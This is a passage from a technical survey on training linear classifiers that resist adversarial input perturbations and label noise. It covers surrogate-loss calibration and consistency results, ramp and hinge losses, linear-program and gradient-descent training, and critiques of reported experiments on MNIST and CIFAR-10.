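Wrong labels are less harmful if they occur at random. Montasser and colleagues assume that some halfspace is robustly correct on every input at radius ε, and that each training label is flipped with the same probability η < 1/2. Even the correct halfspace then has error η on the noisy labels. Their algorithm works for every attack norm and returns a halfspace with robust error at most η + τ at radius cε, for any fixed c < 1 (for example, at ε/2). It runs in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\tau$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-2\eta)$.

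They limit the dual norm of the weights to 1, so that an example is robustly correct exactly when its clean margin $m$ is above ε for weights of full norm. They then minimize the average of

$$\phi(m) = \begin{cases}(1-\lambda)(1 - m/\varepsilon) & \text{if } m \le \varepsilon,\\ \lambda(1 - m/\varepsilon) & \text{if } m > \varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

with λ slightly above η. Setting λ = 0 gives a hinge loss that reaches zero at margin ε. With λ > 0, the loss keeps falling beyond that point, which rewards large margins.

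This reward cancels the effect of flipped labels on distant inputs. Let $z$ be the margin with respect to the correct label. The noise makes it $-z$ with probability η, so for $z > \varepsilon$ the expected loss is

$$(\eta - \lambda)\frac z\varepsilon + \lambda + \eta - 2\lambda\eta.$$

For λ = η this is constant. The table gives the expected loss for η = 0.1:

| Margin for the correct label | Hinge (λ = 0) | Adjusted (λ = 0.1) |
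|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| ε | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 10ε | 1.1 | 0.18 |

The expected hinge loss is higher for an input far on the correct side than for one on the boundary, because the loss is so large when the far input's label is flipped. The adjusted loss removes this penalty.

Montasser and colleagues minimize the loss by stochastic mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent adapted to the norm. For l-infinity attacks, the problem can also be written as a linear program. Since λ < 1/2, $\phi$ is the larger of its two linear pieces, so each example needs two inequalities. The program also constrains the l1 norm of the weights to be at most 1.

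This method requires an estimate of the noise rate, and the rate must be the same for every input. In the one-feature example, the only input far from zero has the wrong label, so the noise is not random. With λ = 0.1, the adjusted loss is lowest at $w = -0.01$, which still has a robust error of 0.9.

### Which losses lead to few robust errors

Since the hinge loss can fail, another loss might do better. A loss is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose expected loss approaches its minimum also has a robust error that approaches its minimum. Consistency is hard to prove directly, so researchers often start with calibration, which applies the same condition at each input separately.

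Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for linear classifiers under l2 attacks. They fix the l2 norm of the weights at 1, so an example is robustly correct when its margin is above ε, and the attack shifts the loss by ε.

The proof uses an input whose two labels are equally likely. If its score is between −ε and ε, the attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct, so the robust error is 1. Outside this range, the robust error is 1/2. A calibrated loss must therefore have its lowest average at scores outside the range. But for a convex loss, the average of $\ell(\alpha)$ and $\ell(-\alpha)$ is never below $\ell(0)$, so a score of zero always minimizes the average loss. The hinge loss gives the same average for all scores between −1 and 1. The argument also works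 for l-infinity attacks if we fix the l1 norm of the weights instead.

Some nonconvex losses are calibrated. The ramp loss, $\min(1, \max(0, (1-m)/2))$, is half the hinge loss with a cap, so an outlier's loss can't exceed 1. Bao and colleagues showed that it is calibrated when shifted right by a β between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1 + e^m)$, is calibrated after any positive shift. Both shifted losses penalize uncertain inputs more when they lie close to the boundary.

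Convex losses can also be calibrated if no input's label is too uncertain. The hinge loss is calibrated if, at every input, the probability of the likelier label exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed amount. The logistic loss needs a larger gap, which depends on the radius. At ε = 0.1, the likelier label's probability must be above about 52.5%.

The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper also claimed that calibrated losses are consistent. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues disproved this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version, which also fixed their definition of calibration. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers of norm 1 if the distribution can be arbitrary. This remains true when the loss is replaced by its worst case over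 the attack.

Their counterexample places inputs on a disc, labels them with a linear rule, and flips the labels with carefully chosen probabilities that differ between regions. The original rule still has the lowest robust error, but minimizing any continuous loss gives a quite different rule. Calibration doesn't rule this out because it is defined for a learner that can choose the best score at each input separately, whereas a linear classifier uses the same weights everywhere.

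The positive results need stronger conditions. Awasthi and colleagues proved that a type of ramp loss is consistent under conditions that include some classifier in the class attaining the lowest loss. Bao and colleagues note that one of these conditions requires a linear classifier with zero robust error, and that convex losses are consistent under the same conditions. Robust separability alone is not sufficient, since in the two-point example minimizing the hinge loss with a small budget fails to find a robust separator even though one exists.

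For other classes of classifiers, *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) strengthened the negative results on worst-case convex losses, using a weaker definition of calibration. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) mentions later proofs that a ramp loss is consistent for typical function classes. Those proofs must rely on conditions that the disc example violates, at least for linear classifiers of norm 1.

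Experiments by Bao and colleagues give mixed support for calibrated losses. On simulated data with two Gaussian classes and some wrong labels near the boundary, the best classifier under the hinge loss left 10.4% of the examples within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% under the ramp loss, but the hinge classifier made fewer errors on clean inputs. On similar data without wrong labels, the hinge loss came close to the lowest robust error.

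They also trained classifiers to distinguish the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits in MNIST, with an l2 attack of radius 0.1. The average robust error over the nine tasks was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss and 13.0% for the sigmoid loss. Calibration does not explain this ranking. The sigmoid loss is calibrated but did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine tasks. The ramp loss did best on average, but its shift was 0.5, outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1 that the corrected theorem requires at this radius. The ramp loss may have its small lead over the hinge loss because it is bounded, but the sigmoid loss is bounded too.

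### From a shared attack budget to the ramp loss

The ramp loss also arises from an attacker with a shared budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, minimize the largest probability of error over all distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The attacker can move some examples far and leave others in place, much like the attacker with a limit on the total shift in the work of Xu and colleagues, who used the hinge loss instead of counting errors.

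For a fixed classifier, let $d_i$ be the distance from example $i$ to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. A duality theorem gives the worst-case error as

$$\min_{t \ge 0}\ \Bigl\{\, rt + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\ 1 - t\,d_i)\Bigr\}.$$

For a linear classifier, $d_i = \max(0, m_i)/\|w\|_{q^*}$. Rescaling the weights doesn't change $d_i$, so we can choose their norm to be $t$, and then $t\,d_i = \max(0, m_i)$. Minimizing over classifiers as well gives

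$$\min_{w,b}\ r\|w\|_{q^*} + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ 1 - m_i)\bigr).$$

This is the ordinary hinge loss capped at 1, with a norm penalty outside the loss. When $r = \varepsilon$, the objective covers every attack that moves each example by at most $\varepsilon$, so it bounds the robust training error at that radius from above.

In the one-feature example with $r = 0.1$, the minimum is at $w = 2$, where the objective is 0.3 and the robust error at ε = 0.1 is 0.1. The cap limits the outlier's loss to 1. But the objective is not convex, and $w = -0.1$ is a local minimum with value 0.91. A descent method that starts from a negative weight stops there, with a robust error of 0.9.

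Ho-Nguyen and Wright found that standard descent methods, applied to a smoothed ramp loss, appeared to reach the global minimum on simple simulated distributions with enough training examples. They also proved that the global minimum is the only stationary point for one separable distribution. For small enough $r$, they showed that the optimal classifier makes the fewest possible training errors and, among classifiers with that many errors, has the largest margin on the examples it gets right. Since finding the fewest errors is NP-hard, descent can't efficiently reach the global minimum on all data unless NP-hard problems are easy.

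### Learners that do not return a halfspace

Two approaches can avoid the hardness results for proper learners. One is to assume more about the inputs, and the other is to allow other kinds of classifier. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) do both in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*. They assume that the inputs have a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a Gaussian. They also assume that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and that extreme values are rare. The labels can be arbitrary.

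Under these assumptions, only a share of order $r$ of the inputs lies within Euclidean distance $r$ of any given hyperplane, so every halfspace is fairly robust to small l2 attacks. But the fastest known method for learning halfspaces on such data fits a polynomial and predicts its sign, and the boundary of a polynomial can pass close to most inputs. Lange and Vasilyan make this method robust in three steps:

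- They fit the polynomial by a convex program that also limits how often random noise changes its output.
- They turn the polynomial into labels with four different thresholds, each used in its own slice of the input space.
- For each new input, they estimate how often random noise would change the label, and they switch the label if this happens too often.

The resulting classifier's clean error is within $O(\tau)$ of the best halfspace's, and at most an $O(r + \tau)$ fraction of inputs lies within distance $r$ of its boundary. The number of examples and the running time are both about $d^{\,1/\tau^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. The earlier proper learners would be much slower here. Typical inputs have length $\sqrt d$, so scaling them to length 1 shrinks the radius to $r/\sqrt d$, and the $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ in the running time becomes $2^{O(d/r^2)}$. For general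 distributions of this kind, every known proper learner takes time exponential in $d$.

In return, the user gives up the weight vector. With a halfspace, one division gives the exact distance from an input to the boundary. Lange and Vasilyan's classifier is a large polynomial with a correction procedure around it, and certifying its robustness requires a separate verifier. The verifier never accepts an input whose classification an attacker could change, but it may reject some safe inputs, and making it fully deterministic requires an unproven assumption about randomness in computation.

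Their result also gives little information about l-infinity attacks. A shift of 0.1 in each of 784 features has Euclidean length 2.8. If the features have variance 1, more than 99% of the inputs from a Gaussian distribution lie within that distance of a hyperplane through the distribution's centre, so the bound on the robust error is useless.

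## Tests on real data, 2019 to 2024

Hardness results describe worst-case data, and real data may be easier. Two studies trained robust linear classifiers on public data sets and compared them with other methods. The 2019 study allowed for mistakes in the training data and measured accuracy on unaltered test inputs. The 2024 study measured accuracy on test images altered by an attacker. Some of the differences between methods in both studies come from tuning.

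### Errors in features and labels

Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, aimed to improve ordinary accuracy when training data are imperfect. They defined one uncertainty set for errors in features and another for errors in labels. In one of their examples, a breast cancer data set, the features come from software that measures cell nuclei in digitized images and can mismeasure them. In another, a survey on contraception, some women may have answered untruthfully, which could make their labels wrong.

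Bertsimas and colleagues use the standard uncertainty set for features, in which each training input may shift by at most ρ in a chosen norm, independently of the others. They put no budget or penalty on the weights. Xu and colleagues had shown that the usual SVM penalty is already a form of protection against shifts, so Bertsimas and colleagues thought that combining it with the uncertainty set would count robustness twice.

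The label set allows at most Γ of the $n$ labels to be wrong. Flipping a label changes an example's hinge loss from $\max(0, 1-m)$ to $\max(0, 1+m)$, where $m$ is the margin for the recorded label. The increase grows with $m$, so the worst case is to flip the labels of the Γ examples with the largest positive margins.

Bertsimas and colleagues write this problem with binary variables, which makes it a mixed-integer program, a type that can take exponential time to solve. The binary variables are unnecessary. The following linear program has the same optimum:

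$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \Gamma r + \sum_{i=1}^n s_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_i \ge 1 - m_i,\quad s_i + r \ge 1 + m_i,\quad s_i \ge 0,\quad r \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $r$ is a penalty for each flipped label. For a fixed classifier, each $s_i$ is the larger of the loss with the recorded label and the loss with the flipped label minus $r$. Raising $r$ lowers the objective as long as flipping the label would increase the loss by more than $r$ on more than Γ examples, so the minimum over $r$ equals the loss after the Γ worst flips. Adding $\rho\|w\|_1$ to both $1 - m_i$ and $1 + m_i$ also protects against l-infinity shifts, and the program stays linear.

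The label set doesn't correct labels that are already wrong. In the earlier one-feature example, minimizing the ordinary hinge loss gives a negative weight, which fits a single outlier but misclassifies the other nine examples. With Γ = 1, the worst case flips the outlier's label whenever the weight is negative, so fitting the outlier no longer lowers the worst-case loss. The optimal weight is zero, which avoids the reversed classifier but makes no predictions.

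### Gains in ordinary accuracy

Bertsimas and colleagues choose ρ and Γ by validation, trying several values and keeping the ones with the best accuracy on held-out examples. The values include zero, so the robust classifier replaces the ordinary one only if it does better on those examples.

When the goal is to defend against an attack rather than to improve clean accuracy, the radius has to reflect what the attacker can do, even if clean accuracy is higher at zero. A gain in clean accuracy is also a poor measure of how many predictions an attacker could flip.

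They first ran a simulation with two features. Each training sample had 25 points around (1.5, 1.5) with label +1, 25 around (−1.5, −1.5) with label −1, and ten outliers around the origin with random labels. They set aside a quarter of the 60 points for validation and tested on 10,000 new points without outliers. The table gives the average test error over 2,000 repetitions, with standard errors of about 0.02 percentage points. The lowest possible error is 1.7%.

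| Training method | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty, no robustness | 2.57% | 2.72% |
| l1 penalty | 2.64% | 2.69% |
| robust to feature shifts | 2.52% | 2.70% |
| robust to label flips | 2.40% | 2.45% |
| robust to both | 2.36% | 2.44% |

Most of the improvement comes from the label set, which suits data with randomly labelled outliers. The improvement was larger at the 90th percentile of test error, where the SVM that was robust to both had an error of 3.3%, compared with 3.9% for the SVM with an l1 penalty.

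The feature-robust SVM and the l1-penalized SVM choose from the same decision boundaries, although the feature-robust SVM had the lower error (2.52% against 2.64%). Both use the l1 norm here, and every nonzero feature-robust solution is a rescaled solution of the ordinary 1-norm SVM with some budget.

The converse also holds. Let $L(B)$ be the lowest average hinge loss of the ordinary SVM with l1 budget $B$. By the rescaling used earlier, robust training at radius ρ minimizes

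$$\frac{L(B)}{1-\rho B}$$

over budgets $B$ below 1/ρ. Since $L$ is convex, the tangent to its curve at any budget where it is still falling lies below the curve, and that budget minimizes the ratio when 1/ρ is the point where the tangent reaches zero. So if we try every ρ and every penalty, both methods produce the same boundaries, apart from ties. The gap in the table must come from which values the researchers tried and how well 15 validation points could rank them. The l1-penalized SVM even did slightly worse than the SVM with no penalty, which suggests that the ranking was unreliable.

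Bertsimas and colleagues then ran tests on 75 public data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Adding robustness to an unpenalized method improved test accuracy on most of them. The largest gains came on difficult problems with many features, where accuracy rose on average by 5.3% for SVMs, 4.0% for logistic regression and 1.3% for decision trees. The average gains over penalized methods were 2.1% for SVMs and 1.2% for logistic regression.

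These averages cover only the data sets that satisfy a decision rule, which the researchers derived from experiments to predict where robustness would help, so they don't estimate the gain on a typical data set. The gains over penalized methods are more relevant, because few people would train an SVM on many features without a penalty. When the norms match, feature robustness can't explain a gain over a fully tuned SVM, which leaves label robustness and tuning as possible explanations.

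### A linear program with a fixed budget

André Bertolace, Konstantinos Gatsis and Kostas Margellos tested a linear program against an attack in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*. They wanted a method that needs neither attacked training examples nor a penalty to tune. Their loss depends only on the clean margin $m$:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 2 - \frac m\zeta\Bigr),$$

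where ζ is the most that an attack can change the score of any permitted classifier. For an l-infinity attack and an l1 budget, ζ = Wε.

We can obtain the same loss from the worst-case hinge loss. Measure the worst-case margin $m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in units of ζ and apply the hinge:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1 - \frac{m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{W\varepsilon}\Bigr) = \max\Bigl(0,\ 1 + \frac{\|w\|_1}{W} - \frac m\zeta\Bigr).$$

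Replacing $\|w\|_1$ with its maximum $W$ turns the first two terms into 2. The resulting loss is never below the worst-case hinge loss in these units, and equals it when $\|w\|_1 = W$, so its average is still an upper bound on the robust error.

The linear program sets the weight budget $W$ to 1 and minimizes the average of $\max(0, 2 - m/\varepsilon)$. The bias counts toward this budget, although the attacker can't exploit it. If the bias takes a third of the budget, the weights have an l1 norm of at most 2/3, and the program guards against an attack at least 1.5 times as damaging as the real one.

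The loss also equals twice $\max(0, 1 - m/(2\varepsilon))$. Dividing the weights and bias by 2ε gives an ordinary 1-norm SVM with a budget of 1/(2ε), so the attack radius enters only through the budget. This resembles the earlier result that a binding l1 budget turns the attack into a larger required margin. Here, however, the user cannot choose the budget. At ε = 0.1 it is 5, even if another budget would give a lower robust error.

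### A guarantee that is always above 1

As in the earlier work, Bertolace and colleagues bound the robust error on new data by the average training loss plus a complexity term and a small confidence term. They also require the bound to hold at once for all radii up to a maximum, which multiplies the complexity term by a factor γ that can be any number above 1.

In the linear program, the largest input value, the budget and the attack radius are all set to 1, so the complexity term is $2\gamma/\sqrt n$. With the chosen $\gamma = \sqrt n/2$, this term is exactly 1 for every sample size. The average loss is also at least 1, because no margin can exceed 1 when the inputs and the budget are at most 1. The bound is therefore at least 2, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

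This choice of γ also leads to a sample size that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence. Only the confidence term shrinks with more data, and a constant 1 remains. With a fixed γ such as 2, the complexity term would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The complexity term contains another error. The paper bounds the complexity of the ordinary margins by $W/\sqrt n$ for inputs with entries between −1 and 1 and an l1 budget of $W$ on the weights. The proof works for the l2 norm but not for this pair of norms. A counterexample has one feature, a constant 1 that carries the bias, and two examples, (1, 1) and (−1, 1). For any choice of random signs, the signed sum has one coordinate equal to ±2 and the other equal to 0, so its l-infinity norm is 2. The complexity is therefore $W$, which exceeds the stated bound of $W/\sqrt2$.

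The standard bound for an l1 budget has an extra factor of $\sqrt{2\ln(2(d+1))}$ when the bias is included, which is 3.8 for 784 pixels. I applied the bound with this factor to one of the experiments, which used 11,982 training images, assuming a radius fixed in advance and a loss capped at 1. At 95% confidence, the robust error exceeds the training loss by at most 1.41 for ε = 0.05, 0.71 for ε = 0.1 and 0.36 for ε = 0.2. The first limit is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and the other two are weak.

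### When the program relies on a single pixel

The radius of 1 also makes the program degenerate. An example has zero loss only if its margin is at least 2ε, and no margin exceeds 1. When ε is at least 0.5, every example therefore lies on the sloping part of the hinge, so the program maximizes the average margin. As with the linear loss, the solution under an l1 budget then puts all the weight on one coordinate, which may be the constant feature used for the bias.

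If pixels lie between 0 and 1, the score of such a classifier never changes sign, because it is either a constant or a multiple of one pixel. If we count a score of zero as an error, the classifier therefore misclassifies every example of one of the two classes.

The experiments used radii from 0.05 to 0.20, where this need not happen, but the largest radius comes fairly close. For one example from each class, $x_+$ and $x_-$, the bias cancels and the two margins add up to $\langle w, x_+ - x_-\rangle$, which is at most 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.2 each example needs a margin of 0.4 for zero loss, so the sum must be at least 0.8. Nearly all the weight must then lie on pixels that are almost white in one image and almost black in the other. At ε = 0.05 a sum of 0.2 is enough, and above ε = 0.25 no such pair can have zero loss.

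### Tests on digits and photographs

Bertolace and colleagues trained classifiers for four tasks. Two used MNIST digits (0 against 1 and 3 against 8), with about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images each. The other two used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs (airplanes against dogs and cats against dogs), with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images each.

The tests compared the linear program with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. The first trains on images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The second uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back into the permitted cube after each. The third, TRADES, combines the loss on unaltered images with a penalty for how much an attack changes the classifier's output.

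The tests used FGSM attacks. On the digits 0 against 1, the linear program and FGSM training both did very well, with FGSM training slightly ahead under stronger attacks. On 3 against 8 and on airplanes against dogs, the linear program had the highest accuracy under attack. On cats against dogs, it did better than ordinary training, which was no better than chance even on clean images.

FGSM is an adequate test here because it finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier wherever the loss has a nonzero gradient. Each PGD step on a linear classifier points in the same direction, so with enough steps PGD ends at the same corner of the cube as FGSM. FGSM training and PGD training then have the same objective, which makes them less distinct as baselines than they look. Any difference in their accuracy comes from step sizes, the number of steps or incomplete training.

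The optimization methods also differed. The researchers solved the linear program with a convex solver but trained the FGSM and PGD classifiers by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 100 images, ten passes over the data and a single random seed. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the loss from those of the budget and the solver.

### Random noise in place of an attack

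The paper also reports scores from RoMA, a procedure that estimates how often random changes to an input cause a wrong prediction. Each score in the table is the average percentage of random changes after which the prediction is correct. The budget is that of the equivalent ordinary 1-norm SVM.

| Radius | Budget | 0/1: ordinary, LP | 3/8: ordinary, LP | Airplane/dog: ordinary, LP | Cat/dog: ordinary, LP |
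|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 99.95, 99.91 | 96.74, 95.96 | 68.73, 83.01 | 51.70, 61.21 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 99.95, 99.85 | 96.70, 92.05 | 68.73, 79.00 | 51.72, 58.13 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 99.94, 99.19 | 96.67, 85.61 | 68.72, 76.86 | 51.74, 57.07 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 99.94, 99.52 | 96.64, 85.99 | 68.69, 71.58 | 51.74, 56.21 |

Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel, so these scores are weak evidence of resistance to an attack. For ordinary training, quadrupling the radius lowers the score by at most 0.1 points. The spread between images also suggests that random changes have little effect. If each image were either always classified correctly or always misclassified, an average of 96.74 would imply a standard deviation of 17.8, and the paper reports 17.4. The score for ordinary classifiers is therefore close to clean accuracy.

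Bertolace and colleagues describe the two methods as comparably robust by this measure, especially on 0 against 1, and the linear program as much more robust on the photographs. On 3 against 8, however, the linear program is 11 points behind at a radius of 0.15. That gap may be acceptable in exchange for resistance to attacks, but readers can't judge that from this table because it contains no attacks.

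On the photographs, the linear program's lead is stronger evidence of a weak baseline than of robustness. Its classifier for airplanes versus dogs at a radius of 0.05, which scored 83.01, is also the solution of an ordinary 1-norm SVM with a budget of 10. So a much better linear classifier could be found without modelling an attacker, but ordinary training missed it, perhaps because it overfitted the 3,072 colour values or stopped too early. As the radius grows and the budget shrinks, the lead falls from 14 points to 3.

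### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would report exact accuracy under attack. Dividing each test example's clean margin by $\|w\|_1$ gives its $\ell_\infty$ distance from the decision boundary, so a sorted list of these ratios gives the accuracy at every radius. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the formula that accounts for how far each pixel can move replaces $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Yin and colleagues used exact attacks on digit classifiers but did not compare training methods.

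The budget also needs tuning. For each method, we would train with several budgets or penalties and choose the one with the highest exact accuracy on validation images under attack at the target radius. We should include the ordinary 1-norm SVM and tune it the same way. It can produce the same boundaries as robust training with an l1 budget, so a large difference between the two would indicate a fault in the tuning or the solver. For gradient training on the worst-case hinge loss, we can compare the loss reached with the optimal value of the linear program to see how far training is from the minimum.

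A separate test set then gives a better guarantee than the complexity bound. For one classifier chosen before testing on the 1,984 test images of 3s and 8s, the true error rate is at most 2.7 percentage points above the test error rate, with 95% confidence. For support vector methods and related optimization problems, *Risk Analysis and Design* (2025) instead estimates the risk under attack from a measure of the solution's complexity. The user can check several types and strengths of attack, and can train on a finite number of altered copies of each example without invalidating the estimate.

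Bertolace and colleagues list as an advantage that their method creates no attacked examples during training. For a linear classifier this saves almost no time, because finding the worst shift requires only the signs of the weights. Solving the linear program can take far longer. For the photographs, the program has about 16,000 variables, and the inequalities for the examples contain about 31 million coefficients. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* notes that general-purpose convex solvers can be inefficient on large problems, and proposes algorithms designed for robust linear regression and classification.

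## Gradient descent in place of the linear program, 2019 to 2026

Most people who train robust classifiers use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It can work on small batches of examples, it handles smooth losses such as the logistic loss, and the same code trains neural networks. With an explicit bound on the norm of the weights, gradient descent and a linear programming solver approach the same minimum. Many users omit the bound, and on robustly separable data the optimization method then determines which of the many robust classifiers they get.

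### One step

For the robust hinge or logistic loss, one full step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac hn\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\bigl(y_ix_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\bigr),\qquad b \leftarrow b + \frac hn\sum_{i=1}^n p_iy_i,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $p_i$ is the pull of example $i$ on the weights. With the hinge loss, $p_i$ is 1 if the worst-case margin is below 1, and 0 otherwise. With the logistic loss, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{m_i})$ for a worst-case margin of $m_i$, so the pull fades gradually. The term $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every nonzero weight toward zero by the same amount.

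The vector in brackets is $y_i$ times the attacked input, so this is the same as attacking each example and then taking an ordinary gradient step. In the running example, with $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$, $x = (0.8, 0.7)$, label +1 and ε = 0.1, the attacked input is (0.7, 0.8). One step on the hinge loss with step size $h = 0.1$ gives $w = (2.07, -0.92)$ and $b = -0.4$, and raises the worst-case margin from 0.1 to 0.31.

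The absolute value has no derivative at zero, so when a weight is exactly zero, subgradient descent uses any number between −1 and 1 in place of its sign. Feng and Paudice use zero, as the PyTorch library does. To enforce an l1 budget, the learner replaces $w$ after each step with the nearest vector whose l1 norm is at most $W$.

For 10,000 photographs with 3,072 colour values each, a gradient descent step over all the data takes about 60 million multiplications. A Newton step of an interior-point method takes nearly 800 times as many, roughly $10{,}000 \times 3{,}072^2/2$, or 47 billion, because it has to solve for all the weights jointly.

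### Which classifier gradient descent approaches

The logistic loss is positive at every margin. On robustly separable data, gradient descent without a bound on the norm of $w$ can therefore always lower the loss by lengthening $w$, and it never reaches a minimum. The length of $w$ grows without limit, but its direction converges. This preference for one direction, which the objective does not specify, is called implicit bias.

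Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, identified the limit for a classifier without bias. Among all weight vectors of Euclidean length 1, it is the one with the largest smallest worst-case margin:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ \bigl(y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr).$$

Let γ be this maximum. Dividing the best $w$ by γ makes its smallest worst-case margin equal to 1 and its length 1/γ, so the same direction solves

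$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a second-order cone program with weight norm $p = 2$. The linear program has the same constraints but minimizes $\|w\|_1$, so the two usually return different classifiers.

The two points from Feng and Paudice, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, illustrate the difference. The last two columns give the l-infinity distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

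| ε | Direction from gradient descent | Direction from the linear program | Distance, gradient descent | Distance, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training by gradient descent at radius 1/8 gives a classifier that withstands shifts of up to 0.44, while the linear program's classifier withstands shifts of up to 0.50. Both withstand the shifts they were trained for. As the training radius ε approaches the largest radius at which the data are separable, gradient descent also approaches the classifier with the largest l-infinity distance.

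Li and colleagues also describe the limit as the minimizer of $\|w\|_2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$ subject to clean margins of at least 1, for some λ that depends on ε. The l2 norm comes from the optimizer and the l1 norm from the attack. A stronger attack gives the l1 norm more weight. In the example, λ is 0 without an attack, 0.32 at ε = 1/8 and at least 1 at ε = 1/4.

These results are for the exponential loss, but the analysis extends to similar losses such as the logistic. With the hinge loss, the gradient is zero once every worst-case margin reaches 1, so descent stops at whatever robust separator it has found, which depends on the starting point and the step size. If ε is too large for robust separation, even the exponential loss has a finite minimizer. Li and colleagues show that this minimizer also solves ordinary training with some explicit norm penalty.

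### How slowly the direction settles

For ordinary training, the known bound on the error in direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Li and colleagues found that training against an l2 attack can make the direction converge much faster. The limiting direction stays the same, because the ordinary maximum-margin classifier is already the most robust one against Euclidean shifts. But if ε is 95% of the margin, lengthening the weights raises the worst-case margin only a twentieth as much as the clean margin, so the weights must grow about 20 times as long to reach the same loss. The part of $w$ that points in the wrong direction stays bounded, so its share of the total shrinks.

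They obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, by moving ε closer to the margin as the planned number of steps $T$ increases. If we ignore the logarithms and the dependence on the sample size, reaching a distance of 0.05 from the limit takes about 400 steps, compared with about 500 million under the bound for ordinary training. However, users would need to know the margin beforehand and choose ε based on it rather than on the attack they expect.

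For an attack norm $q$ strictly between 1 and infinity, Li and colleagues prove only a logarithmic rate. The largest step size their proof allows contains the factor $d^{-(q+2)/2}$, so it becomes extremely small as $q$ grows. In their experiment with two features and $q = 1000$, this factor is $2^{-501}$, but a step size of 0.1 worked without trouble, so the proof's limit is evidently much stricter than necessary.

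For l-infinity attacks the factor reaches zero, so they smooth the norm instead, replacing each $|w_j|$ with $\sqrt{w_j^2 + \lambda}$, which is differentiable everywhere and approaches $|w_j|$ as λ goes to zero. The loss then falls at a rate of about $1/t$, and the direction converges to the solution of the smoothed problem. A smaller λ gives a closer approximation but requires smaller steps, because the permitted step size is $1/(1 + 2\varepsilon/\sqrt\lambda)^2$. With ε = 0.1, that is 1/441 for λ = 0.0001 and about 1/40,000 for λ = 0.000001.

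Their numerical test of l-infinity training used four points for which the best direction is (0, 1) under both the l1 and the l2 norm, with or without an attack. The test therefore shows that gradient descent converges, but it can't show which norm's best direction gradient descent converges to when the two differ.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) reached a similar result on the margin at about the same time. According to Li and colleagues, it compares two ways to update the weights after each attack: taking a gradient step and fully minimizing the empirical risk. The gradient step can reach a given margin in exponentially fewer iterations.

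### How the optimizer changes robust error

Gradient descent favours the l2 norm because it measures the length of each step in that norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to steepest descent, a family of methods that can measure step length in any chosen norm $r$. With the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, the weights approach the direction of the robust separator with the smallest $r$-norm.

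The case $r = 1$ is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Its limit is the solution of the linear program. On the two points above with ε = 1/8, raising the first weight always lowers the loss faster than raising the second, so coordinate descent never uses the second feature and its direction is exactly (1, 0).

Ordinary gradient descent can also be biased toward a small l1 norm if we write each weight as $w_j = a_j^2 - b_j^2$ and train $a$ and $b$. The classifier can still represent the same boundaries. But the smallest value of $a_j^2 + b_j^2$ that produces a given $w_j$ is $|w_j|$, so a bias toward small squares of $a$ and $b$ becomes a bias toward a small l1 norm of $w$. Tsilivis and colleagues call this model a diagonal network. The new problem is not convex, and they prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order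 conditions for an optimum.

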